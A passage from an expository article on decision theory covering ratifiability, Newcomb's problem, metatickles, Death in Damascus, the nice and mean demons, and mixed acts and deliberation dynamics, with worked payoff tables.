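3. For every act b, U(b | a) is the average of the expected utilities of b after each of those results, weighted by how likely each one is. Act a does at least as well as b after every one of these results, so it does at least as well on average. This means that a is ratifiable.
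4. Any act the agent might do is thus ratifiable, and an act that is not ratifiable has a probability of zero.

The example of the dinner guest choosing a bottle of wine illustrates this, in the version where the bottle does not affect the menu. White wine is worth 10 with chicken and −10 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 10 with beef. Suppose the guest will smell the cooking from the street before buying the wine. There are three equally likely smells, which would make the probability of chicken 90%, 70% or 20%, averaging to the original 60%. White is better whenever chicken is more than two-thirds likely, so the guest will buy white after either of the first two smells and red after the third.

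| Smell | Probability of chicken | White | Red | Guest buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 8 | 1 | white |
| Second | 70% | 4 | 3 | white |
| Third | 20% | −6 | 8 | red |

If the guest learned in advance only that they were going to buy white, they would infer one of the first two smells and put chicken at 80%. White would then be worth 6 and red 2, the averages of the first two rows. If they learned only that they were going to buy red, they would put chicken at 20%, and red would be worth 8 and white −6. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, as the lemma requires, although the guest's current 60% probability of chicken favors red.

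Skyrms notes that the agent's experiment might consist of just sitting and thinking, if thinking produces new information. If the agent learns nothing, the lemma implies that it is already certain what it will do.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so an agent that meets the conditions of the lemma is certain from the start that it will take both. Taking one box then has a probability of zero, which leaves its evidential expected utility undefined, so the two theories can't disagree. No agent can meet all the conditions in a problem with no ratifiable act. Skyrms also notes that the game theorist Robert Aumann used the same reasoning, without isolating the idea of ratifiability, to derive a kind of equilibrium from the assumption that players know each other to be rational.

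### Metatickles

Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory without adding a new rule. His argument starts from an imaginary agent that feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once the agent knows whether it has the tickle, its choice gives it no further information about the money. The two kinds of expected utility are then equal, and both favor taking two boxes.

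Most people facing a predictor feel no tickle. Eells replied that a rational agent always has something that does the same job, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which the literature calls a metatickle. Something about the agent led both to the prediction and to the choice, and Eells assumed that this common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only by way of its beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps in symbols. Let C be the common cause and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Then:

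- P(a | T and C) = P(a | T and not C), since C affects the act only through T.
- P(C | T and a) = P(C | T), since independence holds in both directions.
- P(p | T and a) = P(p | T), since the act was evidence about the prediction only through C.

An agent that knows T should therefore assign the same probabilities to the predictions whichever act it considers. Jeffrey made a similar argument without mentioning a common cause. On his account, an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and by then its act gives it no new information.

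Lewis accepted that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent that knows itself this well, but he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Such an agent may be unable to tell how strong its desires are before it acts, or something else may influence it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich added that an agent could know its beliefs and desires but not how they produce its choices. Its choice would then be evidence about that mechanism, and so about the prediction.

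Sobel argues that the defense fails even for ideal agents when neither act dominates the other. In his Popcorn Problem, a moviegoer is nearly sure that the vendor in the lobby has sold out. The theater flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for conscious notice, when and only when there is popcorn to sell. The moviegoer thinks they are very suggestible and will almost certainly go to the lobby only if the signal moves them to. Sobel ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, but these payoffs fit the story:

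| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to the lobby** | 10 | −10 |
| **Stay in the seat** | −1 | 0 |

Suppose popcorn is 95% likely if the moviegoer goes and 1% likely if they stay, and they currently assign a 1% probability to going. Their overall probability for popcorn is then about 2%. Going has a causal expected utility of about −9.6 and staying about −0.02, so a causal theorist stays. The evidential expected utilities are 9 for going and −0.01 for staying.

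Suppose the moviegoer deliberates as Eells described, recalculating as their own inclination becomes clear. Seeing that going has the higher evidential expected utility makes them more confident that they will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end, causal expected utility also favors going, so the two theories agree on an act that Sobel considers plainly irrational. The moviegoer started out nearly sure that there was no popcorn and has since learned only where their own evidential reasoning was leading.

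Jeffrey's test of ratifiability leads to the same advice. If the moviegoer decides to go, popcorn is very likely whatever they then do, so going is ratifiable. If they decide to stay but find themselves on the way to the lobby, that would suggest that the signal was at work, and going would again look good, so staying is not ratifiable. Under Skyrms's definition, both acts are ratifiable. Supposing that the moviegoer stays makes the probability of popcorn 1%, and at that probability staying is better than going (−0.01 against −9.8). Skyrms's test therefore permits the act that Sobel thinks is right but does not select it.

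### Deliberation that ends with two boxes

Eells said little at first about how an agent comes to know its own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reviews an earlier model by Skyrms that explains this. In the model, the agent becomes more confident that it will do whichever act currently has the higher evidential expected utility. Huttegger finds that an evidential agent can get stuck in this process.

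Let d be the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box, minus its probability given that the agent takes two. The expected value of taking one box exceeds that of taking two by $1,000,000 × d − $1,000, so one box has the higher expected value when d is above 0.001. If predictions are 99% accurate for both acts, d is 0.98. Skyrms assumed that d shrinks toward zero as the agent approaches certainty about its choice. An undecided agent therefore moves toward taking one box until d falls to 0.001, where the two acts tie and deliberation stops. The agent is then nearly certain that it will take one box. An agent that starts out nearly certain of taking two boxes ends up certain of it.

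Huttegger asks why a rational agent should stop thinking merely because two acts are tied, when it could still learn something about the box from its choice. In his own model, the agent keeps learning about itself, and the two conditional probabilities keep approaching each other whatever it currently expects to do. The agent may lean toward one box at first. But once the difference d between these probabilities falls below 0.001, even if it has not reached zero, taking two boxes has the higher evidential expected utility, and the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both.

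Huttegger does not claim that the theories always agree. If an agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, its choice may remain evidence about what is in the box however long it reflects. Huttegger says that such an agent does not regard itself as acting with integrity, since it thinks that something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what it does. This is a serious limitation, because such knowledge is a natural explanation of the predictor's success in Newcomb's problem.

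Khan finds a further limit to Huttegger's approach in a problem where deciding on either act gives the agent a reason to prefer the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent ends up taking two boxes whatever path the conditional probabilities follow as they approach each other. In the problem Khan studies, the outcome can depend on that path, so Huttegger's approach needs extra, more questionable assumptions to bring the theories together.

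### Limits on agreement

Skyrms also considers whether any account of deliberation could guarantee that causal and evidential expected utility coincide when the agent acts. The agent is then certain of its act, so the evidential expected utilities of the alternatives are undefined, and the comparison must use the values they approach as the agent nears certainty. Skyrms requires the probabilities of the states given each act to change continuously, which rules out a jump into agreement at the last instant. The agent must also be coherent, so that nobody can sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It is a theorem that no process meeting both requirements brings the two kinds of expected utility together from every coherent starting point.

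The nice demon case shows that evidential and causal expected utilities can differ even after the agent settles on an act. For a coherent agent that starts out certain that the demon is right, the evidential expected utilities of acts 1 and 2 stay at 1 and 2. The causal expected utilities end at 1 and 0 if the agent settles on act 1, and at 0 and 2 if it settles on act 2. Neither causal pair matches the evidential pair, though the two theories rank the acts differently only if the agent settles on act 1. Skyrms grants that someone defending agreement between the theories might reply that certain kinds of rational agent should not start out with such beliefs. Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, also gets agreement only by restricting what the agent believes.

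One set of restrictions is enough to prove agreement for mixed acts. The proof assumes that:

1. the agent knows the probabilities with which it will do each act
2. each act has at least some small minimum probability, so that every evidential expected utility is defined
3. only acts with the highest expected utility, by the agent's own way of calculating it, get more than that minimum
4. nothing affects which act the agent ends up doing except the probabilities it has settled on.

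Under these assumptions, the act is like the result of a coin toss whose odds the agent already knows. The agent learns nothing from the result about why it settled on those odds, and so nothing about what the predictor learned by studying it. The probability of each prediction is therefore the same given any act, so the two kinds of expected utility are equal and the same mixed acts are stable under both theories. In Newcomb's problem, both theories give one-boxing only the minimum probability. The agent's self-knowledge need not be perfect either. If its estimate of its own probabilities is slightly off, the two expected utilities differ slightly, and under suitable continuity conditions the difference disappears as the estimate improves.

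The fourth assumption matters most. It fails if the predictor can foresee how the coin will land, and also in the case of the nice demon. If both acts are possible and the demon is certain to match whichever one occurs, its prediction must vary with the result of the toss. The assumption therefore excludes the starting beliefs that Skyrms used, which is why the proof and the theorem do not conflict. In the assumption's defense, an agent that learned about causes by acting at random would take such a perfect match as a sign that its choices affected the prediction, as the narrator of Leslie's twenty thousand trials might. On that view, if the assumption fails, the agent has probably misjudged what causes what. But this defense relies heavily on the agent's randomness. People and machines often act without first settling on exact odds, and hidden influences may affect both the act and the prediction.

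## Several ratifiable acts, and ratifiable acts that pay badly

Skyrms's nice demon, which rewards the agent for acting as predicted, gives the simplest example of a problem with more than one ratifiable act. The payoffs are:

| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does act 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent does act 2** | 0 | 2 |

The agent is certain that the demon's prediction is right, so if the agent learned which act it would do, that act would be the better one. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, although one yields twice as much as the other.

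Each prediction is also self-fulfilling. An agent that expects the demon to have predicted act 1 does best by doing act 1, which makes the prediction correct, and the same is true of act 2. The agent therefore can't use the demon's accuracy to choose between the acts, because the demon would be right either way. In Newcomb's problem, only the prediction of two boxes is self-fulfilling, because an agent that expects a prediction of one box still does best by taking both.

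A causal theorist's recommendation depends on how likely the agent initially thinks it is to do each act. If the agent's probability of doing act 1 is q, act 1 has a causal expected utility of q and act 2 has 2(1 − q). The two are equal when q is two-thirds. An undecided agent, with q at one-half, compares 0.5 with 1 and does act 2. An agent that is 90% sure it will do act 1 does act 1 and gets the smaller reward. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent becomes surer that it will do act 1, which increases act 1's lead.

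Skyrms regards cases like this as a harder test than Newcomb's problem for agents that know themselves well. The Ratifiability Lemma implies that such an agent will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do when it faces the nice demon, because both acts are ratifiable.

### Whether the right act may depend on what the agent expects to do

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) discusses theories on which what a person "subjectively ought" to do at a given time sometimes depends on what they believe they will do at that time. Hare and Hedden call this claim Decision Dependence. What a person subjectively ought to do depends on their beliefs rather than on the facts. For example, a hungry guest at a party subjectively ought to eat the delicious-looking hors d'oeuvres even if, unknown to the guest, the food carries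 a lethal strain of botulism.

Causal decision theory implies Decision Dependence in the case of the nice demon. Suppose two agents face the same demon and the same payoffs, but one is 60% sure it will do act 1 and the other is 70% sure. On this theory, the first should do act 2, which has an expected payoff of 0.8 against 0.6 for act 1. The second should do act 1, which has an expected payoff of 0.7 against 0.6 for act 2.

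This looks odd because the agent wants to know what to do, and the answer depends on what it was going to do anyway. A habit or a passing mood could make an agent expect to do act 1, and that expectation would then count in favor of act 1. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, says that causal decision theory's prohibitions are sometimes "fickle". The theory forbids act 1 while the agent is undecided, but permits it once the agent is confident that it will do it.

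Causal theorists can reply that the agent is only using its evidence. Its expectation about its own act is evidence about the prediction, and the prediction determines which act carries the reward. Fusco holds in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that decision dependence arises "natively" from a standard rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence, together with the formula for causal expected utility. An agent that is 90% sure the reward is on act 1 would lose by betting on act 2 at these stakes, whether it learned about the reward from the demon's notes or by observing itself.

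*Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) argues that agents should not make a binding choice until they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. Joyce uses this requirement to answer Andy Egan's alleged counterexamples, in which every act is unratifiable. It helps less with the nice demon, because an agent that starts out 90% sure of act 1 only becomes surer of it by processing more information about its own inclinations.

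The causal reply shows that act 1 is the better choice for an agent with that expectation, but not that the expectation was reasonable. Someone who has always taken the first thing offered has evidence that they will do so again. An agent that has no such record and can see that act 2 pays double has little reason to start at 90%. Critics of Decision Dependence have a stronger case when the expectation has no such support, but they are then objecting partly to the agent's beliefs and not only to the decision rule.

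### Choosing among ratifiable acts

Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* describes two rules for choosing among ratifiable acts. The agent could choose the one with the highest causal expected utility by its present beliefs, U(a), or the one with the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that it is chosen, U(a | a), which equals its evidential expected utility. In one case where the rules disagree, an agent that is 90% sure it will do act 1 chooses act 1 under the first rule and act 2 under the second.

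The rule for choosing among ratifiable acts can greatly affect how much an agent should expect to get. Both acts are ratifiable in the version of Newcomb's problem with a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes after a prediction of one. If x is the agent's present probability for a prediction of one box, taking one box is worth $2,000x − $1,000 more than taking two. An agent that chooses by present utility therefore takes one box if x is above one-half and both if x is below it. With an accurate predictor, such an agent can expect about $1,000,000 if x is just above one-half, but about $1,000 if x is just below it. An agent that chooses by utility given the act takes one box whatever x is.

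When the predictor never errs, utility given the act is the diagonal payoff, so the second method is the correct-prediction rule applied to the ratifiable acts alone. The agent chooses as if it could select the prediction, but only from predictions it would have no reason to depart from. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, calls the resulting theory V-ratificationism, where V stands for evidential expected utility. The theory ranks every ratifiable act above every unratifiable one, then orders the acts in each group by V.

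Spencer has also proposed a principle that counts against choosing by utility given the act: it is permissible for an agent to choose an act if the agent knows that it will choose that act and that the act is better than every alternative. Gallow explains the argument with a version of the nice demon in which Amelia's fairy godfather has put $1 in envelope a if he predicted a, or $2 in envelope b if he predicted b. Suppose Amelia knows that she will take a and that the prediction is accurate. She can then work out that a holds $1 and b holds nothing, so she knows that a is better. Spencer's principle therefore permits her to take a, but any rule that always requires b forbids it.

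Gallow accepts that such rules conflict with the principle, but shows that causal decision theory does too. Casey also must choose between two envelopes. If his fairy godmother predicted c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted d, she put a larger sum in d, say $100, and nothing in c. Casey is 99% sure that he will take c, and he is right. If 99% confidence is enough for knowledge, he knows that c is better. But c has a causal expected utility of 0.99 × $1 = $0.99 and d has 0.01 × $100 = $1, so causal decision theory requires him to take d. If 99% seems too low for knowledge, a higher confidence and a larger prize give the same result.

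A causal theorist might deny that Casey knows he will take c by insisting that knowledge requires certainty. If Casey were certain of taking c, causal decision theory would no longer favor d. But if Amelia were certain of taking a, her probabilities given b might be undefined, and a rule that uses them might give her no advice. Gallow thinks that other ways of denying that Casey has this knowledge would work equally well for Amelia.

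Spencer suggests that nobody can know that one thing is better than another while assigning it a lower expected value. Gallow offers a counterexample. Grant is known to be six feet tall. Emilia is almost certainly five feet tall, but there is a tiny chance that a growth ray has made her thousands of feet tall. Her expected height can then exceed Grant's, even though one can know that Grant is taller. Similarly, it can be rational to buy insurance while knowing that one won't need it, if there is some chance of being wrong and the possible loss is large enough.

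Gallow therefore rejects the principle. This seems right, because a small chance of a very large payoff can outweigh something the agent knows in the everyday sense. A narrower principle, limited to cases where the act known to be better also has the higher causal expected utility, would still permit Amelia to take a. But a defender of utility given the act has little reason to accept this narrower principle, because the principle already gives weight to the agent's present expectations about what it will choose.

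### When the only ratifiable act is a poor one

Both ways of choosing among ratifiable acts assume that the agent should first set aside the unratifiable ones. The following table shows what can go wrong with that step:

| | Predictor predicted a | Predictor predicted b | Predictor predicted c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent does a** | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent does b** | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **Agent does c** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

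Suppose the predictor never errs. If the agent learned that it would do a, it would prefer b, which pays 10 instead of 9. If it learned that it would do b, it would prefer a for the same reason. If it learned that it would do c, it would still prefer c, since c pays 1 and the others pay nothing. Only c is ratifiable, so both rules select it and the agent gets 1. The agent would have got 9 if it had done a or b and the predictor had predicted that act.

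If an agent gives each prediction a probability of one-third, a and b each have a causal expected utility of about 6.3, and c has about 0.3. Act c has the highest causal expected utility only if the agent is more than 90% sure that the predictor predicted c. The correct-prediction rule permits a or b and rules out c.

If the agent could choose only between a and c, both would be ratifiable, and an agent going by utility given the act would choose a, which has a utility of 9, against 1 for c. Given only b and c, it would choose b for the same reason. When all three acts are available, the agent chooses c, because a and b each make the other unratifiable by a margin of 1. Adding b to the choice between a and c therefore makes the agent switch from a to c, which is worse than both a and b.

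Skyrms published an example of this kind in 1984, which Spencer adapts as Three Shells. The payoffs are the same as in the table, except that the ratifiable shell pays 5 when predicted. Spencer holds that whether the agent should choose that shell depends on what it believes. It should choose the shell if it is confident that it will, because it then expects the other two to be empty, but it should not choose the shell without that confidence.

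Schwarz's example has larger sums. A black box and a white box are filled as follows:

- If the predictor predicted black, the white box holds $1,000,000 and the black box $2.
- If it predicted white, the black box holds $1,000 and the white box $1.
- If it predicted that the agent would open neither, both boxes are empty.

Opening neither box pays one cent and is the only ratifiable act. But an agent that trusts the predictor can be sure of getting at least a dollar if it opens a box. Schwarz thinks that taking the cent is clearly not the only rational choice.

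Skyrms describes an example from Wlodek Rabinowicz, a game in which two players have three acts each. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose their middle act. If the players know enough about each other's reasoning and cannot use mixed acts, the middle acts are the only ratifiable ones. But each player's middle act is weakly dominated by both of the others, meaning that each of the others does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and sometimes better. In the three-act table, c is the best response to a prediction of c, whereas in Rabinowicz's game a player certain that the opponent will choose the middle act would do just as well with any of the three.

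Egan describes a three-option case, credited to Anil Gupta, in which a medical condition replaces the predictor. Someone can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Cigar smokers tend to have lesions that would make cigarettes better for them, and cigarette smokers tend to have lesions that would make cigars better. Not smoking would be worst for both groups, but it is best for non-smokers. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable act, yet it looks like the worst option to someone confident of having one of the smokers' lesions. Egan concluded that cases of this kind refute every form of ratificationism, the view that rational acts must be ratifiable.

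One response is to stop using ratifiability as a first filter. On Spencer's theory, causal expected utility can guide an agent only if some act has the highest causal expected utility both on the agent's present beliefs and on the supposition that the agent does it. Spencer's reason is that an agent can't choose an act on the grounds that it is best if learning of the choice would make the agent stop believing that. In the three-act table, c meets both conditions for an agent that is nearly certain of doing c. No act meets both for an undecided agent, and Spencer holds that some other measure of value must then guide the choice. Gallow also rejects the filter in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. His revised causal theory sometimes ranks an unratifiable act above a ratifiable one, which he counts as a virtue.

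### Whether ratificationism can be defended

Johan Gustafsson replied to Egan with a new version of ratificationism, intended to give the intuitively right recommendations in Egan's cases, including the one with three options. In the three-act table, only c is ratifiable by the ordinary definition. A ratificationist who wants to recommend a or b must therefore either make more acts available or change what has to be ratifiable.

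Schwarz takes the first course. He suggests that an agent really chooses a state of mind, such as being decided on a or being undecided between a and b. States of indecision work like mixed acts. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between a and b, and the predictor foresees the toss but not the result, so it is equally likely to predict a or b. Both acts are then worth 9.5 and neither is preferable, so the toss is ratifiable. An agent who goes by utility given the act prefers the toss, worth 9.5, to c, worth 1. An agent who goes by present utility also prefers the toss to c, unless it is more than 90% sure that the predictor predicted c.

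This removes the problem only if the agent loses nothing by being undecided. Schwarz himself asks what the agent should do if someone severely punishes indecision. If the predictor leaves nothing for an agent that tosses a coin, c is again the only good option that passes.

Changing the definition carries a different risk, that the new rule reduces to evidential decision theory. One revision would also admit any unratifiable act whose evidential expected utility is at least as high as that of every ratifiable act, and then choose the admitted act with the highest such utility. This admits a and b, whose utility is 9 against 1 for the ratifiable act, and gives the desired answer. But the act with the highest evidential expected utility is always admitted and always chosen, so the revised rule is the same as evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy, it selects taking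 one box, whereas Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to justify taking both.

A better repair is to test sets of acts. A set is stable if, whichever act in it the agent supposes it will do, every act that is then best is also in the set. The agent considers only stable sets that contain no smaller stable set. From the acts in those sets, it chooses one with the highest utility given that it does that act. In the three-act table, the sets are {c} and {a, b}, so the agent chooses a or b. In Newcomb's problem, the only such set contains just two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. With the nice demon, each act is its own set, and the agent chooses act 2.

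Gustafsson's defense therefore succeeds to the extent that it shows Egan's claim that no form of ratificationism could handle the three-option cases was too strong. But it does not vindicate the original test. Jeffrey required ratifiability because he thought a rational agent should not prefer another option on learning what it was going to do, and an agent that does a because {a, b} is stable would still prefer b on learning that it was going to do a. The repair would not satisfy Spencer either, because an agent already almost certain that it will do c, and so almost certain that a and b will yield nothing, would still have to choose a or b.

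## Decisions in which no act is ratifiable

If act c were removed from the three-act table above, the agent would have no ratifiable act. The same happens in any problem where every prediction is self-defeating, because an agent that expects a particular prediction does better by falsifying it.

### Death in Damascus and the Mean Demon

The best-known example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), which adapts an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says it will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Versions of the story go back at least to the ninth century, according to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019).

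Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which it fills in weeks ahead on the basis of highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book names the city he is in, and otherwise he survives. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the payoffs are:

| | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Man stays in Damascus** | 0 | 10 |
| **Man goes to Aleppo** | 10 | 0 |

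If the man learned that he was going to Aleppo, he would have strong evidence that Death would be there, and would prefer to stay. If he learned that he was staying, he would prefer to go. The correct-prediction rule permits either act, since both have a payoff of 0 when the prediction is correct.

Skyrms's Mean Demon has the same structure but unequal losses. The agent is certain that the demon's prediction is right.

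| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does act 1** | −50 | 0 |
| **Agent does act 2** | 0 | −100 |

Here the correct-prediction rule selects act 1, because a loss of 50 is better than a loss of 100. But an agent that knew it would do act 1 would also know that act 2 would result in no loss, so act 1 is not ratifiable. Act 2 is not ratifiable either, for the same reason.

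The demon need not be perfect. If it is 80% accurate for each act, an agent who learns that they will do act 1 expects to lose 40 by doing act 1 but only 20 by doing act 2. Act 1 is ratifiable only if the demon's accuracy for that act is two-thirds or less.

The figure of two-thirds also marks the point at which the agent has no preference between the acts. Let q be its probability that the demon predicted act 1. The causal expected utilities are then

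- act 1: −50q
- act 2: −100(1 − q).

The two acts' expected utilities are equal when 50q = 100 − 100q, so q = 2/3, and each is then about −33.3. Act 1 is better if q is lower, and act 2 is better if q is higher. Since the demon is always right, q is also the agent's probability of doing act 1. An agent that becomes more than two-thirds sure of doing act 1 therefore has a reason to do act 2, and one that becomes less than two-thirds sure has a reason to do act 1.

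An agent with no ratifiable act cannot meet all the conditions of the Ratifiability Lemma, which limits what it can know about itself. Skyrms shows that if the agent doesn't know how it would break a tie, it can know that it will maximize expected utility only if q is exactly two-thirds. Both acts then maximize expected utility, so knowing this amounts to knowing that it will do one or the other.

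### Harper's remedy

In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) proposes that the man in Death in Damascus should choose by chance. He treats the problem as a game against Death and assumes that Death can predict which mixed act the man chooses but not how the coin lands. If the man decides to toss a fair coin, his decision gives him no reason to think Death is in one city rather than the other. Staying, going and tossing the coin are then all worth 5, so he has no reason to change his mind, and the toss is ratifiable.

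Death could exploit any other odds. If the man stays in Damascus with 60% probability, Death can wait there and will miss him only 40% of the time. A man who expects this would rather go to Aleppo. With even odds, he survives half the time wherever Death waits.

Suppose that when the demon in the Mean Demon case foresees a mixed act, it makes its prediction at random with the same odds, using a separate draw. Doing act 1 with a probability of two-thirds is then ratifiable. The agent loses 33.3 on average, which is less than the certain loss of 50 or 100 from a correctly predicted act.

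Reed Richter had argued that such cases favor evidential decision theory, using a game in which two partners each choose between two acts. If both choose the first, each gets 10. If they choose differently, each gets 100. If both choose the second, each loses 1,000. Richter thought that an agent who expects its partner to make the same choice should choose the first act to avoid the loss. But that act is unratifiable, because an agent certain that its partner will choose the first act would do better with the second. Harper replies that choosing the first act about 92.4% of the time is ratifiable. If the partner mixes in the same way, each gets 16.8 on average, compared with 10 if both always choose the first act.

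In this example, an agent that requires ratifiability gets a higher payoff than one that follows Richter's advice, provided that the partner copies the agent's odds but not the result of the agent's draw. If no act is ratifiable even when the agent can mix acts, Harper's theory gives no advice. Harper accepts this because he considers such cases "genuinely pathological".

### When a ratifiable mixed act exists

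Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that there is always a ratifiable act, pure or mixed, if two conditions hold. Let m be a mixed act that does a with probability α and b with probability 1 − α. The conditions are:

1. Randomizing costs nothing. Given any prediction, m yields the payoff of a with probability α and the payoff of b with probability 1 − α.
2. Randomizing carries no evidence of its own. For every prediction p, P(p | m) = α × P(p | a) + (1 − α) × P(p | b).

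The result is simple to prove for two acts. Suppose that neither a nor b is ratifiable, and let g(α) be the causal expected utility of a minus that of b, supposing the agent does a with probability α. Then g(0) is positive, because an agent who is sure to do b would prefer a. Likewise, g(1) is negative, because an agent who is sure to do a would prefer b. By the second condition, g is continuous, so it is zero for some α between 0 and 1. At that α, a and b have the same causal expected utility, and by the first condition so does every mixture of them. The mixed act that does a with probability α is therefore ratifiable. For the Mean Demon, g(α) = 100 − 150α, which is zero at two-thirds.

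Halpern's proof covers any finite number of acts. For each mixed act m, the best acts are all those, pure and mixed, that would have the highest causal expected utility if the agent learned that it would do m. The set of best acts for m is never empty, and if it contains two acts, it also contains every mixture of them. The set also depends continuously on m, in the sense that if a sequence of mixed acts approaches m, and a sequence of best acts for them approaches n, then n is a best act for m. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem then implies that at least one m belongs to its own set of best acts. That m is ratifiable because no act would have higher causal expected utility if the agent learned that it would do m.

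Halpern shows that the result can fail without the second condition. The agent must choose between a red box and a blue box. An extremely accurate predictor has put $1,000 in the box it expects the agent to leave and nothing in the other. Neither box is a ratifiable choice, but choosing each with probability one-half is ratifiable when both conditions hold.

Now suppose the predictor puts the $1,000 in the red box whenever it foresees that the agent will randomize, whatever the odds. An agent that learned it was going to randomize would then prefer to take the red box outright. An agent that learned it was going to take the red box outright would expect the money to be in the blue one. Randomizing still costs nothing, but it is now strong evidence about where the money is. If α is the probability of choosing red, the advantage of red over blue is $1,000 for every α below 1 and −$1,000 when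 α is 1. The advantage is never zero, and no act is ratifiable.

Even a small charge for randomizing can leave an agent with no ratifiable act. If randomizing cost $1 in the original red-and-blue problem, an even mixture would be worth $499 to an agent expecting to mix evenly, while either box alone would be worth $500. The mixture would therefore not be ratifiable, and neither box would be ratifiable once the agent had settled on it. Harper considers such cases pathological, but Halpern disagrees because randomizing takes mental effort. Halpern also doubts that rationality always requires a ratifiable act, and would have the agent follow causal decision theory and accept any later regret.

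### Deliberation that moves toward balance

Skyrms's model of deliberation, applied to causal expected utility, gives another account of how an agent could arrive at intermediate odds. At each step, the agent calculates the value of each act and the value of its present state of indecision, which is the average value of the acts, weighted by the agent's probability of doing each. It then becomes somewhat more confident that it will do an act that looks better than indecision, adjusts its beliefs about the prediction to match, and calculates again.

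Harper records one of Skyrms's formulas for this process. Let A be the amount by which an act's expected utility exceeds that of the present state of indecision, or zero if it does not exceed it. Then

new probability of the act = (k × old probability + A) / (k + the sum of A over all acts).

The number k measures the agent's caution, with higher values producing smaller steps. When an agent with k = 100 faces the Mean Demon and starts out evenly divided, the first few steps are:

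| Step | Probability of act 1 | Expected utility of act 1 | Expected utility of act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | −25.0 | −50.0 |
| 1 | 0.556 | −27.8 | −44.4 |
| 2 | 0.586 | −29.3 | −41.4 |
| 3 | 0.606 | −30.3 | −39.4 |
| Balance | 0.667 | −33.3 | −33.3 |

Act 1 looks better at first, but its lead shrinks as the agent becomes more likely to do it. A less cautious agent may overshoot. With k = 1, the probability of act 1 jumps from 50% to 96%, then drops to 2%. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate steps can swing back and forth like this, but settles if the steps shrink suitably over time.

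Arntzenius, in *No Regrets*, builds a decision theory on these balance points. It starts from a maxim, named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. If the rule for changing beliefs is continuous and there are finitely many acts and states, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves at least one set of beliefs unchanged. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent always has such a set of beliefs and, if there are several, has one with the highest expected utility.

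For Arntzenius, making a mixed decision just means having certain probabilities for one's own acts when deliberation ends. People seldom have a device that can act for them with chosen odds, and adding one would change the decision problem. His theory therefore evaluates only the agent's beliefs about what it will do, not the acts themselves, which he admits is odd.

The man in Damascus still has to stay or go, and he can't decide which just from knowing that he should be evenly divided between them. Harper suggests that a man who has reasoned himself into this state has become a chance device, so if he has to act, he will stay or go with equal probability without needing a coin.

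Armendt suggests, more practically, that the agent can "just pick" at balance, because the acts are tied there. Armendt also denies that the agent has to reach balance before causal decision theory can advise it. If it runs out of time, it should take the act with the highest causal expected utility on its current beliefs. Joyce, in his reply to Egan, holds instead that an agent that can keep deliberating without penalty should assess its acts only at balance. Skyrms allows that if an agent sees in advance that no act is ratifiable, it may as well take the act with the highest current expected utility, despite the regrets it expects.

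Picking is harmless in the agent's own estimation, but how the agent picks can affect what a predictor foresees. Suppose the agent reaches balance with the Mean Demon and always breaks ties in favor of act 2. A demon that knows this habit will predict act 2, and the agent will lose 100. If the agent's tie-breaking instead produces act 1 two-thirds of the time and the demon can't foresee the result, the agent can expect to lose only 33.3.

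### When the predictor foresees how indecision ends

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) distinguishes predictors that foresee only the odds of a mixed act from predictors that foresee which act it will produce. Plommer argues that Death must be able to foresee the act, since the point of the story is that nobody can cheat Death. If so, the man cannot value a coin toss by averaging the values of staying and going.

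Plommer explains the mistake with a bet on pets. An animal shelter has tossed a coin to decide whether to send an owner two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But a friend proposes that the owner bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Since both animals are the same species, the owner is sure to lose, even though the average value of the two bets is zero.

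Similarly, a man who is evenly divided between Damascus and Aleppo thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going to either one is worth 5. But if Death foresees how his indecision will end, remaining undecided is worth 0. He would therefore rather go straight to either city, but as soon as he decides on one, he prefers the other. This breaks Halpern's first condition, because when Death is in Damascus, the supposedly random choice always keeps the man there.

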